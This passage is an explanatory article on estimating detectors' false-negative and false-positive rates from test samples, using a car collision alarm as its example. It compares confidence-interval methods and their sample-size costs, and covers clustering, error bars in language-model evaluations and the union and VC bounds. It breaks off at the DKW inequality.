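# Confidence intervals for false-positive and false-negative rates, and what they cost in samples when validating safety

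## What a test sample can say about an error rate

A detector of unsafe events uses data about a situation to decide whether to raise an alarm. Collision warnings in cars and fault monitors on robots work this way. Every such detector sometimes stays silent when harm is coming and sometimes raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. Before anyone relies on a detector, somebody has to find out how often it makes each mistake. This is called validation, and it usually means running the detector on a finite set of cases whose true outcomes are known. Confidence intervals and related methods are used to infer the detector's error rates in use from its error rates in that sample. These methods need data, and data on unsafe events are hard to collect because testers must wait for near-crashes or stage them.

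### An alarm and its two error rates

A car's alarm might be required to miss at most 5% of unsafe events. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of alarm on recorded driving. An unsafe event is one that would lead to harm if nothing intervened, so Luo and colleagues judge each case by what would happen without a warning. Otherwise, if a driver heard a correct alarm and braked in time, the alarm would be counted as false.

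Suppose 100,000 short clips of driving contain 100 unsafe events, and the alarm behaves as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Unsafe events | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

Statisticians call the class that a detector looks for "positive", which here means unsafe events. The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe events that the detector misses, here 5 in 100, or 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, here 999 in 99,900, or 1%. Prevalence, written ρ, is the share of all cases that are unsafe events, here 0.1%.

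The false-negative rate is calculated over the unsafe clips and the false-positive rate over the safe ones. The five misses are 5% of the 100 unsafe clips but only 0.005% of all the clips. Even an alarm that never sounded would be wrong on only 0.1% of all the clips. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022), which builds failure predictors for drones and robot arms, bounds the two rates separately because a predictor with a small overall error can still predict poorly. The 99,900 safe clips provide no information about the false-negative rate, which can be estimated only from the M unsafe events in the sample.

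Most detectors compute a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold. In the simplest version that Luo and colleagues describe, a program predicts where the surrounding cars will be, the score is the predicted distance to the nearest one, and the alarm sounds when that distance falls below a set value. A separate threshold, on the true future distance, defines which events are unsafe. The developer can adjust only the alarm threshold. If an event is unsafe below two metres, an alarm set at a predicted two metres will miss the unsafe events where the program overestimated the distance and predicted more than two metres. An alarm set at four metres will catch more of them, but it will also sound for many cars that would never have come close.

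An alarm that always sounds has a false-negative rate of 0% and a false-positive rate of 100%, and one that never sounds has the reverse. Between these extremes, the achievable combinations of the two rates depend on how far the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap. Collecting more validation data does not remove this overlap, though a better score might.

### What a confidence interval claims

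Suppose a tester collects 100 unsafe events and the alarm misses three of them. The observed miss rate is 3%, but the true rate, meaning the rate over an unlimited number of such events, may be lower or higher. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 8.5% for the true rate.

A confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated sampling, has a fixed probability of producing an interval that contains the true value. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) note in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that this definition is not in dispute. Suppose a thousand testers each tried the same alarm on a fresh set of 100 unsafe events and computed a 95% interval for its false-negative rate. Their intervals would vary, but on average at least 950 of them would contain the true rate. The 95% therefore describes the procedure. Jerzy Neyman,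 the statistician who laid out the theory in 1937, considered whether the same probability applies to a particular interval once it has been computed, and wrote that the answer "is obviously in the negative".

Morey and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a mean. It takes two observations and reports the whole number line if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of these intervals contain the mean, but anyone who sees the result can tell whether it does. A tester could get a 95% interval for the car alarm's error rate in a similar way, by rolling a twenty-sided die and reporting "between 0% and 100%" on every roll except a 20, and an empty interval on a 20. This procedure is valid even though nobody has tested the alarm. Testers need unsafe events to get an interval that is also narrow enough to use.

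*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes the same limitation in terms of betting. Someone can safely offer odds of 19 to 1 on a 95% procedure before the data arrive, but may want to withdraw the offer after seeing them. The statistician Arthur Bowley complained about this limitation when Neyman first presented confidence intervals, and wondered aloud whether the "confidence" was a "confidence trick". Giving a probability for this alarm's own rate also requires a prior judgement about which rates were plausible before the test.

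The misreading is very common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval. All six were false, according to the study's designers, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all, and experience made no meaningful difference. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire, so the 2% is probably best treated as a rough figure. Even *What are confidence intervals?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, introduces the interval as a range "likely to contain" the parameter before it explains repeated sampling.

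The 95% coverage also depends on assumptions. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that it holds only for intervals computed from valid models, and they count how the analysis was conducted among the assumptions. If a tester tries several analyses and reports the most flattering one, the 95% no longer applies to the reported interval.

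### The limit and the failure probability

Almost every validation claim involves two small numbers that readers confuse. The limit, ε, is the highest error rate that the validation is meant to allow. For the car alarm it is 5%, which means the alarm may miss at most one in twenty of the unsafe events that drivers meet on the road. The test's failure probability, δ, is the probability, over possible draws of the sample, that the tester will make a false statement. Confidence is 1 − δ.

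Testers often set both the limit on the miss rate and the chance of wrongly concluding that the alarm meets it at 5%. The resulting claim, "we are 95% confident that the alarm catches at least 95% of unsafe events", uses 95% in two unrelated senses. Notation does not reliably distinguish them, because *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) uses α for the limit, while Shafer and Vovk use ε for the error probability of a prediction.

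Suppose the alarm catches all thirty unsafe events in a test. An alarm with a true false-negative rate of exactly 5% would do this with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the result supports a limit of ε = 5% only at δ = 21%. At δ = 5%, the same result supports no limit below 9.5%, because an alarm that misses 9.5% of unsafe events catches thirty in a row about one time in twenty. A tester can lower δ by collecting more evidence about the same alarm, but needs a better alarm to lower ε.

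δ caps the chance that any given alarm that exceeds the limit will be approved. It is not the share of approved alarms that exceed the limit. If a hundred firms submit alarms that all exceed the limit to a tester who works at δ = 5%, up to five will pass on average, and every one of those approvals will be a mistake. The chance of approval comes closest to δ for an alarm just over the limit, and is usually far lower for much worse alarms. For example, an alarm that misses 20% of unsafe events would catch thirty in a row about once in 800 attempts.

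### Estimating, certifying, tuning

How much evidence a tester needs depends on what the validation is for. Sometimes the goal is to estimate the error rate. An insurer pricing the remaining crashes or an engineer choosing between two alarms needs an estimate with a margin on both sides. An interval from 0.6% to 8.5% gives them that, though imprecisely.

A regulator may care only whether the rate is below the limit. Checking this is called certifying. The alarm is finished, the limit is fixed, and the outcome is either "shown to be below 5%" or "not shown". Greenland and colleagues explain how certifying relates to estimating. A tester can test any hypothetical rate against the data, and a confidence interval contains the rates that the test does not reject. Certifying tests only the limit. The alarm fails on the data above because three misses in 100 are compatible with rates well over 5%.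 This does not prove that the true rate exceeds 5%.

The remaining job is tuning, where the developer has a score for the alarm but no threshold yet, and wants to use the sample to set one that keeps the false-negative rate below the limit. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) formalizes this for a wide class of errors by choosing the setting from the data so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is no higher than the limit. Farid and colleagues go further and use the data to train the whole failure predictor, with upper bounds on its errors that hold with probability 1 − δ over training sets.

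If there are too few data when tuning an alarm, the developer can move the threshold until the alarm always sounds, which meets the limit on misses without any evidence. This option isn't available when certifying a finished alarm. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety allows an always-on alarm, so they also aim for a low false-positive rate. Like the twenty-sided die, such an alarm technically satisfies a guarantee but is useless.

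Estimating an error rate requires a two-sided statement, such as "the alarm misses between 0.6% and 8.5% of unsafe events". Certifying and tuning require only a one-sided statement, such as "the alarm misses at most 7.6%". Both statements follow from the same three misses in 100, at 95% confidence. The one-sided limit is lower because the full 5% failure probability is assigned to the upper end instead of being split between the two ends. The reduction is similarly small in an example about lead in soil from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US research laboratory. PNNL's *Two-Sided Confidence Interval* gives a 90% interval around a mean of 11.9 parts per million that runs up to 12.5, while its *One-Sided Confidence Interval* gives an upper bound of 12.4. Dropping the lower limit therefore lowers the upper one only modestly if nothing else changes. It also makes the result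 less informative, since an upper limit of 5% fits both an alarm that misses 4.9% of unsafe events and one that misses none, and it gives no information about false alarms.

### Independent and exchangeable cases

All the figures so far assume that the unsafe events are independent draws from one distribution: each comes from the same mix of roads, drivers and weather, and one event doesn't help predict the next. Clips from a hundred separately and randomly chosen drives come close to this. But if all hundred clips show one driver tailgating one lorry, an alarm that misses the first may well miss them all. The binomial calculation would treat them as a hundred independent events, though they provide little more evidence than a single clip. Farid and colleagues count a whole run of the robot as a single case, so the moments within a run may depend on each other as long as the runs do not.

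Some guarantees need only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the converse is not true. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives sampling without replacement as an example. If a tester draws clips at random from a finished archive without putting them back, each near-crash drawn leaves fewer to find, so the draws depend on each other, but every order is still equally likely. For infinite sequences, *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) treats exchangeability and independent draws from one distribution as equivalent assumptions, based on a theorem of Bruno de Finetti.

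Luo and colleagues rely on the difference between independence and exchangeability. Their calibration set, the labelled cases they use to set the threshold, could consist of clips from many different driving scenes, while the alarm in use receives several clips in a row from one scene. Those new clips are not independent of each other. But any single one is exchangeable with the calibration clips, meaning that all orderings of it and the calibration clips are equally likely, and the guarantee requires only that. Luo and colleagues still call exchangeability a strong assumption, though it is weaker than independence. Both assumptions fail if the calibration clips come from summer roads and the alarm is used in winter.

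Luo and colleagues concede that thirty unsafe events are too few to prove with high confidence that a finished alarm misses fewer than 5%, even if it caught all thirty. Yet they claim that about thirty are enough to tune an alarm to a guaranteed 5% miss rate, with few false alarms. They explain that tuning gives a different kind of guarantee, although tuning an alarm to a guaranteed rate would seem to include certifying it. How many cases does each task need, and what does a developer give up by choosing the one that needs fewer?

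## How many samples a confidence interval needs

A tester estimating an error rate must first decide how wide the confidence interval can be. If w is its half-width, then w = 0.01 means one percentage point on either side of the observed rate. The number of cases needed then depends on how much the observed rate can differ from the true rate by chance.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the cost of a narrow interval

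In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on this kind of chance variation that holds for every error rate and every sample size. Let p be the true error rate and p̂ the rate observed in n independent cases. Then

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ w) ≤ 2e^(−2nw²)

The tester wants this probability to be at most δ. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2w²)

At 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.69, so an interval of one percentage point either way takes 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,450 cases.

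Narrowing the interval takes many more cases because the formula divides by w². At 95% confidence, a margin of two percentage points either way takes about 4,600 cases, one point takes 18,450 and half a point takes 73,800. Random deviations partly cancel, so the number of errors in n cases typically strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n. The observed rate therefore strays by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and halving that takes four times the data. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer cases, because n depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ. Going from 95% to 99% confidence at one point either way raises the count from 18,450 to about 26,500.

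The count is so high because the proof uses a ceiling that holds for any error rate. Each case has a score X, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. For any positive number s, the chance that the observed rate exceeds p by w or more is at most e^(−snw) multiplied by the n-th power of the average value of e^(s(X−p)). Hoeffding replaced that average with e^(s²/8), a ceiling that holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. Choosing s = 4w then gives e^(−2nw²), and doubling this allows for deviations in the other direction. The ceiling is close to the actual average for a fair coin toss, where the variance p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25. It is looser for an alarm that misses 5% of unsafe events, where the variance is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum.

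### Intervals that use the small variance of rare errors

The observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which statisticians call its standard error. In large samples the observed rate roughly follows a normal distribution, so it stays within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. Setting w equal to 1.96 standard errors gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/w² = 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0001 ≈ 1,825

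for a 5% rate and a margin of one point. Hoeffding's inequality demands ten times as many. The lower variance accounts for a factor of 5.3, and the remaining factor of 1.9 is slack in the exponential bound, which would be there even for a coin toss.

The normal calculation is only an approximation, and it can fail badly when errors are few. Several other intervals use the lower variance too, and some of them keep a guarantee at every sample size. Bernstein's inequality puts the variance into the exponent:

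P(|p̂ − p| ≥ w) ≤ 2 exp(−nw² / (2p(1 − p) + 2w/3))

The Chernoff bound takes Hoeffding's proof and leaves out the ceiling, using the exact average of e^(s(X−p)) instead. The chance of observing a rate of q or higher, when the true rate is a lower value p, is then at most e^(−n·KL(q, p)), where

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a true rate of p accounts for an observed rate of q. The same bound holds for observed rates below p.

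To turn such a bound into an interval, the tester keeps every possible true rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising. The Clopper-Pearson interval does this with exact binomial probabilities instead of bounds on them, and it gave the earlier interval of 0.6% to 8.5% for three misses in 100 unsafe events. An alarm with a true miss rate of 8.5% would miss three or fewer of the 100 events with probability 2.5%, and one with a rate of 0.6% would miss three or more with the same probability.

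The Wilson interval keeps every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and computes the standard error from p itself. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The textbook interval, usually named after Abraham Wald, computes the standard error from the observed rate instead. So if the alarm misses nothing, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, however few events the tester collected. With no misses in thirty events, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11.4%.

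| Method | 95% interval from 3 misses in 100 | Cases for ±1 point at a 5% rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0% to 16.6% | 18,450 | at least 95% |
| Bernstein | 0.2% to 13.6% | 3,750 | at least 95% |
| Chernoff (Kullback-Leibler) | 0.4% to 10.0% | 3,720 | at least 95% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1,930 | at least 95% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 1,840 | about 95% |
| Wald | −0.3% to 6.3% | 1,825 | often well below 95% |

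(For Hoeffding, Bernstein and Chernoff, the case count is the number that keeps the observed rate within a point of a true 5%. For the others it is the number at which an observed 5% gives an interval two points wide.)

There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a plain error rate, since Clopper-Pearson gives the same guarantee at the same width with about a tenth of the data. Hoeffding's one advantage in planning is that the tester doesn't have to guess the error rate in advance. All the other counts in the table depend on the guess of 5%. If the alarm really misses 10% of unsafe events, the same 1,825 events still give a valid interval, but its margin is about 1.4 points, which is wider than the tester wanted. All of the counts, including Hoeffding's, also assume that the developer finished the detector before the test. Training or choosing it on the same cases requires more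 samples.

### Relative precision

A margin of one point is reasonable for a 5% error rate and useless for a rate of 0.1%, where it cannot distinguish a good detector from one ten times worse. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, therefore set the margin as a fraction of the rate itself. If the tester wants to know p to within a fraction r of its value, then w = rp, and the normal calculation becomes

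n = 1.96² × (1 − p)/(r²p)

For a margin of 20% of the rate either way, 1.96²/0.2² is 96, so the tester needs about 96/p cases. A fraction p of those cases will be errors, so the tester should expect to see about 96 errors, whatever the rate. For a 5% rate, one percentage point is a 20% margin, so the formula gives 1,825 cases again.

| True error rate | Margin (20% of the rate) | Cases, Hoeffding | Cases, Bernstein | Cases, binomial variance | Errors expected |
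|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 18,450 | 3,750 | 1,825 | 91 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 461,000 | 19,500 | 9,500 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 points | 46 million | 197,000 | 96,000 | 96 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 points | 4.6 billion | 1.97 million | 960,000 | 96 |

Each tenfold drop in the error rate multiplies the binomial sample count by ten and Hoeffding's by a hundred. Bernstein's inequality still needs only about twice the binomial count as the error rate falls, so a guaranteed bound need not require an impractical number of samples if it takes the variance into account.

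The figure of about a hundred errors also comes up when people estimate other small probabilities by counting. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which concerns very unlikely outputs of language models, says that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% standard error takes about 10¹¹ runs. That is a hundred occurrences, and a 10% standard error corresponds to a 95% margin of about 20%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), which concerns the chance that a model reproduces a passage from its training text, says that estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably takes about 100,000 samples, which is again a hundred occurrences. Seeing an event at least once takes far fewer samples. For a 1% event, about 300 samples give a 95% chance.

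The precision an estimate needs depends on its use. McGrath and Burke recommend relative margins between 10% and 50%. A 50% margin requires about 15 errors, and the interval around a 1% rate then runs roughly from 0.5% to 1.5%. A 10% margin requires about 384 errors. A developer choosing between alarms with miss rates of 4% and 5% needs a margin near 10%. An insurer who only wants to know whether a loss happens once in a hundred cases or once in a thousand can use a margin near 50%.

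A fixed margin can also produce samples that are far too small. For a rate of 1% and a margin of four percentage points either way, McGrath and Burke calculated that the Wald formula gives a sample of only 24 cases. The resulting "95%" interval contains the true rate just 21% of the time, mostly because 24 cases usually include no errors. When they set the margin relative to the rate instead, within their recommended range, the Wald interval's coverage stayed between 92% and 95%, and the four interval types they compared performed similarly. So the choice of formula matters most when the tester has seen few errors.

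### Only unsafe events count towards the false-negative rate

For a false-negative rate, the n in all these formulas is M, the number of unsafe events. If the alarm misses 5% of them, estimating that rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 unsafe events. If one in 1,000 clips of ordinary driving contains an unsafe event, the tester must record and label about 1,800/0.001 = 1.8 million clips. In general, if a fraction ρ of natural cases contain an unsafe event, collecting M events takes about M/ρ cases.

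Nearly all of those 1.8 million clips are safe, so they can be used to estimate a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.015 percentage points, but the false-negative rate only to within 1 percentage point. If a better alarm misses only 1% of unsafe events, estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value takes 9,500 unsafe events, which means collecting 9.5 million clips.

Testers can avoid the division by ρ if they collect unsafe events on purpose, by staging near-crashes on a track, simulating them or searching crash archives. This does not in itself bias the false-negative rate, because that rate does not depend on the number of safe cases. With 1,800 staged events, they get the one-point margin without recording 1.8 million clips.

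The estimated rate can be wrong if the collected events differ from those on the road. Suppose unsafe events come in two kinds, and the alarm misses 2% of cases where a vehicle ahead brakes hard and 12% of cases where a car cuts in from the side. If 70% of real unsafe events are of the braking kind, the alarm's true false-negative rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%. Braking is easier to stage, so a test track might produce a mix of 90% braking and 10% cutting in, for which the rate is 3%. Staging more events in that mix would narrow the interval around 3%. A tester who records the kind of each event and knows the real mix can correct the estimate by reweighting, but this doesn't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

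A sample with extra unsafe events also cannot be used by itself to estimate how often an alarm will be right in use. Suppose an alarm has a 5% false-negative rate and a 1% false-positive rate. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe clips, 99% of its alarms are correct. On the road, with one unsafe event in 1,000 clips, only about 9% of its alarms are correct, because there are 999 false alarms for every 95 correct ones. To calculate the road figure from the test results, the tester needs to estimate ρ from natural driving or accident records.

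### Why testers must label silent cases

Reviewing only the clips on which the alarm sounded saves labelling time, but it cannot measure the false-negative rate. In the earlier example, the alarm sounded on 1,094 of 100,000 clips, of which 95 were unsafe and 999 were safe. Reviewing those clips gives the share of alarms that were correct, but not the number of unsafe events among the 98,906 silent clips. If there were none, the false-negative rate is 0%. If there were five, it is 5%, and if there were 95, it is 50%. Even reviewing ten times as many alarms would not show which of these rates is right.

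A tester can still compare two alarms by running both on the same drives and reviewing only the clips on which at least one sounded. If one alarm caught 95 unsafe events and the other caught 76, the second alarm's catch rate is 80% of the first's. The total number of unsafe events cancels out of this ratio but remains unknown, so both alarms could still be missing most of them.

Labelling a random sample of the silent clips lets the tester estimate the false-negative rate, but a precise estimate takes many labels. Suppose the tester labels all 1,094 alarmed clips and 1,000 random silent ones. The 98,906 silent clips contain only five unsafe events, so the sample will probably include none. Finding none in 1,000 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with unsafe events in up to 0.3% of silent clips. That would mean about 296 missed events and a false-negative rate of up to 76%. If the sample includes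 one unsafe event, it represents about 99 missed events, and the estimated false-negative rate rises to 51%. A margin of one percentage point requires finding about 91 misses, which would mean labelling about 1.8 million silent clips, so this method saves no labelling compared with reviewing clips at random.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, faced this problem with a more common kind of event. They used language models as "scanners" to read transcripts of other AI systems' test runs and flag runs spoiled by a flaw in the test. The hardest part of their plan was estimating what share of flaws a scanner catches. They calculated that, for a scanner that really catches 85%, testing on about 100 confirmed flaws would put the lower limit of the confidence interval near 78%. If 10% of transcripts contained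 a flaw, someone would have to read about 1,000 to find those 100.

Mohl and colleagues instead aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. They weighted each checked transcript by the number of transcripts it represented in its group. They still struggled to find 100 flaws, and the intervals stayed wide. For one scanner that looked for broken tools, the estimated catch rate was 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while judging the transcripts. If that made them more likely to agree with a scanner that had raised no flag, the catch rates are too high, and the intervals don't account for that error.

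### Clustered cases and effective sample size

Several unsafe events from one drive provide less evidence than the same number from separate drives. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)c

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and c is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases from the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide the same precision.

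Suppose the tester collects 1,800 unsafe events from 180 drives, ten from each, and c is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is 1,800/3.7, or about 486, so the margin around a 5% miss rate is 1.9 points instead of 1. To get back to the original margin, the tester needs 3.7 times as many events, which means 666 drives at ten events each.

Recording more events on the same drives helps much less than adding new drives. With 180 drives and c = 0.3, the effective sample size can never exceed 180/0.3 = 600, however many events each drive supplies. When c is 1, all the events in a drive have the same outcome, so 1,800 events from 180 drives have an effective sample size of only 180. The tester might as well then keep one event from each drive and put the effort into finding new drives.

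### Error bars in language-model evaluations

Developers test language models on fixed lists of questions and report the share of correct answers. Estimating that share is statistically the same problem as estimating the share of unsafe events missed, and until recently few developers reported an interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 papers on such benchmarks, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

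In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the standard treatment, which regards the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The score then has a standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller warns mainly about clusters of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or one question repeated in many languages. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error that allowed for clustering was 3.05 times the naive one. Squaring the ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so the 9,622 questions had the precision of about 1,000 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so the effect of clustering has to be measured for each data set.

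Miller also calculated that detecting a true gap of three points between two models with 80% probability takes 969 independent questions, under plausible assumptions about how far the models agree on which questions are hard. Repeating each question can partly substitute for adding new ones. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats help little, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers but not the variation due to which questions were chosen. Rerunning one staged near-crash many times has the same limitation.

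Even a large test can fail to separate models with close scores. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined the published scores of nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Each would have been significant at the 5% level on its own, but not after Chandrahas corrected for all 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models. The models' individual answers were not public, so Chandrahas could not compare them question by question, which would probably have left fewer gaps in doubt.

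Miller's intervals rely on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticized its use for small tests. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and simulated 200 data sets for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones contained it close to 95% of the time, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

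The 2.5-point shortfall that Bowyer and colleagues report is an average over all accuracies, most of them far from 0% and 100%. A detector's miss rate should be close to 0%, where the normal approximation is at its worst. For an alarm that truly misses 5% of unsafe events, an exact calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true rate in only 88% of tests with 100 events and 78% of tests with 30. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal interval works well for tests with thousands of questions, but even "a few hundred" cases can be too few. McGrath and Burke calculate that coverage is 45% for 600 cases at an error rate of 0.1%, because more than half of such samples contain no error.

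Arawjo checked a wider range of methods on tests with 15 to 100 questions, using both simulated scores and random subsets of real benchmark results, and also favoured Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong scores. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed data many times and measures how much the result varies. Its intervals were too narrow in nearly all cases at these sizes. When errors are rare, this happens because a sample may contain no misses, in which case every resample of it also contains none.

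Many developers let a language model grade the answers and then compute statistics as if a person had graded them. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false findings. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement between the model and the human graders was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so if the grader is biased, a larger sample just narrows the interval around the wrong value.

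Clustering is harder to correct when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates by changing names and numbers. Qiu kept the number of problems at 100 and varied the number of templates. With 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points across draws. With ten templates and ten variants of each, it was 9.24 points. An interval that treated the problems as independent stayed about equally wide, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

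The penalty was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones, because tasks from the same project are only slightly more alike than tasks from different projects. But Qiu found that resampling whole projects, a method similar to Miller's clustered standard errors, did not fix the intervals. With tasks from two projects, the corrected intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with tasks from one project they never did. The correction estimates the differences between projects from those in the sample, so it cannot estimate them from a single project.

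Qiu restored coverage to between 93% and 98% by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' published results on the same tasks, and widening the naive interval accordingly. A tester who stages every near-crash at one track has the same problem as the developer with a single software project. Results from that track cannot show how much the alarm's miss rate varies between places, so the tester needs events from other places.

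## What it costs to choose or train the detector on the same data

The intervals so far apply to a detector that the developer finished before the test. But developers usually try many versions on their data and keep the one that did best. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describes all learning as this kind of selection, in which a learner starts with a set of candidate rules and picks one by its measured accuracy. Measured accuracy depends partly on luck, so the best-scoring candidate's measured accuracy is usually higher than its true accuracy.

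Suppose a developer tests 20 alarms on the same 100 unsafe events, and each alarm's true miss rate is 10%. If an alarm misses only four events, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 8.9%, which is below the true rate. Any one alarm has only a 2.4% chance of missing four or fewer. But if the 20 alarms make their mistakes independently, there is a 38% chance that at least one of them will, and the developer will keep that one. With 100 alarms, the chance is 91%.

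### The union bound

The simplest correction uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several mistakes is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. This is called the union bound. To keep the total at δ over k alarms, the tester allows each alarm a failure probability of δ/k. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

n = ln(2k/δ) / (2w²)

At 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, testing one alarm requires 18,450 unsafe events, testing 20 requires 33,400, testing a thousand requires 53,000 and testing a million requires 87,500. The count grows slowly because the number of alarms, k, appears only inside the logarithm. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, calls this logarithm the price of learning which candidate is best. In the 20-alarm example, the correction raises the upper limit for four misses from 8.9% to 12.9%, which is above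 the true miss rate of 10%.

The correction needs an explicit failure probability for each candidate. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) points out that when the number of candidates grows with the sample size, purely asymptotic statements about each candidate do not imply a statement about all of them together.

The candidates can get unequal shares of δ. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives each candidate c a weight P(c) and allows its interval a failure probability of δP(c). The weights must sum to at most 1, and the developer must fix them before seeing the data. Langford's example is a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. The 90% interval for its true error is 30% to 47% if it is a single rule fixed in advance, and widens to 26% to 51% if it is one of many candidates and has a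 weight of 0.1.

Langford also shows that nobody can improve this correction much without more information about the problem. If every candidate makes mistakes independently of the others, the chance of a false statement is close to δ. At the other extreme, if all the candidates are copies of one rule, the correction is unnecessary. Real candidates fall somewhere in between, and the more alike they are, the more the union bound overcorrects.

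### Families with infinitely many detectors

An alarm with an adjustable threshold is an infinite family of alarms, so ln k is infinite and the union bound gives no finite bound. Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the different alarm patterns a family can produce on a finite sample. If ten clips are sorted by predicted distance to the nearest car, the car alarm's threshold can cut the list in only eleven places, so the family produces 11 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns.

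The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family of detectors is the size of the largest set of cases on which the family can produce every pattern of flagged and unflagged cases. For a threshold on one score it is 1, because any threshold that flags the more distant of two cars also flags the nearer one. For a weighted sum of ten measurements with adjustable weights and threshold, it is 11. For dimension d, the number of patterns on n cases grows roughly like n^d at most, so its logarithm grows slowly.

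Let S(2n) be the largest number of patterns that the family can produce on 2n cases. The classic VC bound is

P(some detector's observed rate is off by more than w) ≤ 4 S(2n) e^(−nw²/8)

The 2n appears because the proof compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a detector's observed rate were far from its true rate, the observed rate would probably also be far from the detector's rate in the second sample. The two samples together contain 2n cases, on which the family has only finitely many patterns.

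At 95% confidence and a margin of one point, this bound needs about 1.5 million unsafe events for a single threshold and about 14 million for the weighted sum of ten measurements. These are worst-case figures, and later proofs have improved the constants. A neural network can have a VC dimension in the millions, and then the bound exceeds 100% at any realistic sample size.

### Choosing one threshold is nearly free

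For a single threshold, the developer can do far better than 1.5 million. An alarm's miss rate at threshold t is the share of unsafe events whose predicted distance is above t. The true rates at all thresholds form one curve and the observed rates form another, and the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap between the two:

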